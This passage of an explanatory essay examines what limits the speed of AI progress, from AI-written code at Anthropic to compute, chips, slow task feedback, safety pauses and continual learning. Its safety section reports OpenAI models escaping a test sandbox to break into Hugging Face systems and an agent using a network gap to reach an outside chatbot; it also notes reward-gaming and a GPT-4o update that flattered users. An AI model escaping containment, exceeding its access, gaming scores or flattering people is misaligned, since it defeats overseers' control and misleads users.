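Part of this speed may come from AI itself, because developers now use their models to build the next ones. In 2026, The Next Web reported that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Decoder reported over 90%. In a securities filing in October, Anthropic reported that the share was over 90% in September and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

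Writing code is only one part of research, and speeding up one part has a limited effect on the whole. If a part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If coding once took 40% of a project and became 45 times faster, the project would finish only 1.6 times sooner. More code isn't always more progress either, since a model can write long programs that an engineer would have kept short.

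Anthropic has therefore tried to measure the rest of the work. As Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September, the company published this figure with other measures of the pace of AI development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026.
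2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind and how much of it AI did.
4. A separate Claude model rated each kind on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least an equal collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of the work fully autonomously.

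Anthropic's models rated Anthropic's own models, so the rater may share the blind spots of the model it rates. For example, both may overlook what an engineer decided in a conversation that nobody wrote down. The rise from February is probably real, because a constant bias would have inflated both figures, but the exact 26% is less reliable.

The index also measures who does the work rather than how much sooner it gets done, and people are poor at estimating the time saved. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of the time, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are far better now, but timing the work is still more reliable than asking people how much time they saved.

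CORE-Bench tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same results. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. The Next Web describes an internal test of judgement at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April. Choosing what to do next is much of what a senior researcher does, but agreeing with people more often doesn't show that Claude chooses better than they do.

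### Training runs and experiments

A large training run lasts weeks or months, and its chips and methods are mostly fixed when it starts. Faster progress makes long runs less attractive, because a run that starts later can use better methods. Epoch AI's researchers worked out the trade-off in 2022. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, a run that ends on a given date after *L* years achieves an amount proportional to

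*L* e^(−*gL*),

which is greatest when *L* = 1/*g*. With computing needs halving every eight months and chips doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, *g* is about 1.3 and the best length is about nine months. Epoch AI's own figures gave a maximum of 14 to 15 months. Faster progress therefore shortens the longest sensible run, but cannot remove the wait for one to finish.

Experiments take even more computing power than the final training runs (see the sixth section). A company with a million AI researchers would still have to queue their experiments on the chips it owns. According to The Decoder, in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's report, AI improves itself without human help and only computing power limits the pace.

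One of the main disagreements about the future speed of AI is how tight that limit would be. More AI researchers will speed up progress even with the same chips if good ideas can replace experiments, but they will mostly wait if every idea needs a large test. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on the staff and computing of four leading AI companies since 2014. Researchers and computing could replace each other in one version of their model, but each was of little use without the other in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. Ten years of data from four companies are not enough to choose between the two. The second version seems more plausible for large models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable invention showed its full benefit only at large scale.

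Customers compete for the same chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September 2026 because its Astra model was using so much capacity.

### Chips and power stations

Software can spread in minutes, but expanding the supply of chips requires factories that take years to build. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA said a data centre takes two or three years to build, while a new transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight.

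These delays limit how much AI can run, but they have less effect on how fast it improves. A developer can install a more efficient model on existing chips without waiting for a new factory. Capacity also keeps growing as earlier orders are completed. OpenAI's capacity tripled during 2024 because the company and its suppliers had ordered the buildings and chips long before. But a sudden increase in demand would take years to satisfy.

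### Waiting for the result

Models learn quickly where a computer can check the answer at once, as with a mathematical problem or a program that must pass a set of tests. Many valuable tasks take much longer to judge. Suppose training needs 500 rounds, and in each one the model tries some tasks and learns from the scores. The training would take three and a half days if each task took ten minutes, 16 months if each took a day, and five centuries if each were a business plan that needed a year to succeed or fail. Running more copies of the model gives more attempts per round but doesn't shorten the round.

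Long tasks also give less information for the effort. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, pointed out in 2025 that a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, however much the model wrote. If the model passes only 1% of the time, the average is 0.08 bits. Olmo 3's practice answers averaged over 10,000 tokens each. Training on long tasks resembles natural selection in that both work from a single result at the end. Training then has to spread the credit or blame for that result over thousands of steps.

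Developers can reduce the problem by scoring intermediate steps, simulating the outside world or having another model act as judge, but each of these methods can teach a model to score well without doing the job. It has also become hard to measure how well models do long tasks. Anthropic quotes METR as saying that Claude Mythos Preview was near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. Each further step therefore depends on writing and checking tasks, which is slow and expensive.

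### Safety testing

In 2026, safety became a visible cause of delay. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and score, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

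A second pause followed within weeks. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that on 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the job ran for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

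Testing can also stop the release of a finished model. At the end of September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead.

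Some of these delays are now routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to each next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

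The two pauses so far have caused only a small delay, about 25 days in total. If the computing needed for a given result halves every eight months, it falls by about 7% in that time. An agreement between companies could have a much larger effect. Siddiqui reports that at an OpenAI staff meeting, Altman discussed possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, and Anthropic has said that it would be good for the world to have the option of one. Neither had led to a binding agreement by early December 2026.

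### Learning on the job

The most serious objection to comparing how fast people and software improve is that people learn every day, while most deployed models don't. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, they leave, and the teacher writes notes on what went wrong for the next student to read before playing. Notes alone wouldn't produce a saxophonist, because each student has to practise.

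The same problem arises in an office. After six months, a new employee knows which client dislikes phone calls, which spreadsheet is unreliable and when the manager means no. She learned much of this from small corrections, without noticing. A model with better general knowledge may still repeat in June a mistake that somebody corrected in January. Monthly improvements in benchmark scores don't help with this, because no benchmark covers that particular office.

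Developers currently deal with the problem mainly by giving the model text to read. Claude Opus 5's training covers nothing after May 2026, but it can read up to a million tokens at once. At two tokens per word, that is half a million words, which a person reading 240 words a minute would need more than four uninterrupted working days to finish. A user can give it a project's entire history along with a question.

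A long context uses a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for each token, which it needs to produce later tokens. In a model built like Qwen 3 32B, these results take up about 260 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens would fill 260 gigabytes, four times the size of the weights. Language models are cheap to run because a chip can process many conversations at once, but a chip that holds one conversation this long has no room for hundreds of others.

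Memory files are much smaller. The agent saves notes on what it has learned and reads them at the start of the next session. Notes work well for facts and rules, such as which client dislikes phone calls. They can still be used after a change of model, and a manager can read and correct them. But the model has to select what is worth writing down and find it again when it matters, and some skills are very hard to put into words.

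The unfamiliar games in the seventh section give an idea of how much a model loses when it keeps only notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its notes alone and 99.9% when it also kept its earlier reasoning, with its weights fixed in both cases. A model can learn almost everything it needs for a game of a few hundred moves without changing its weights, as long as its full reasoning fits in the context, which it won't for a job that lasts for years.

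Changing the weights during use is called continual learning, and it already works in narrow cases. In September 2025 the makers of Cursor, a coding tool, described how they retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They released a new version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, and used the results to train the next one, all within about two hours. The updated model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The method suits this job unusually well because the model handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and gets clear feedback on each within seconds. Few office tasks produce so much clear feedback so quickly.

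Researchers have also had models write their own training material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write notes on its implications and train on those notes. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5% correct answers. After the researchers rewarded the model for writing useful notes, training on its notes gave 47.0%. But as the model trained on more passages in a row, its accuracy on questions about the earlier ones fell.

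Forgetting is one reason the leading models still arrive as dated releases in late 2026. Another is the energy needed to run a separate set of weights for each customer, because those customers could not share a batch. By the second section's estimate, serving one user alone takes about 20 joules per word, compared with 0.3 in a full batch. Small additions to shared weights, such as LoRA, avoid most of this extra energy use but limit how much each customer's version can learn.

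Safety reviews are another obstacle. OpenAI tests a particular version before release, and a model that changed every day could drift from the version it tested. Learning from users has also gone wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and later said this had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

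None of these obstacles looks permanent, but for now people are better than software at learning the details of one workplace. How much this matters depends on the job. A freelance translator with a different client every week relies mostly on general skill, which a new model can improve for all its users every few months. A hospital administrator relies on years of local knowledge. But when the administrator leaves, the hospital has to teach a successor almost from the beginning, while a new model can read its predecessor's notes on its first day.
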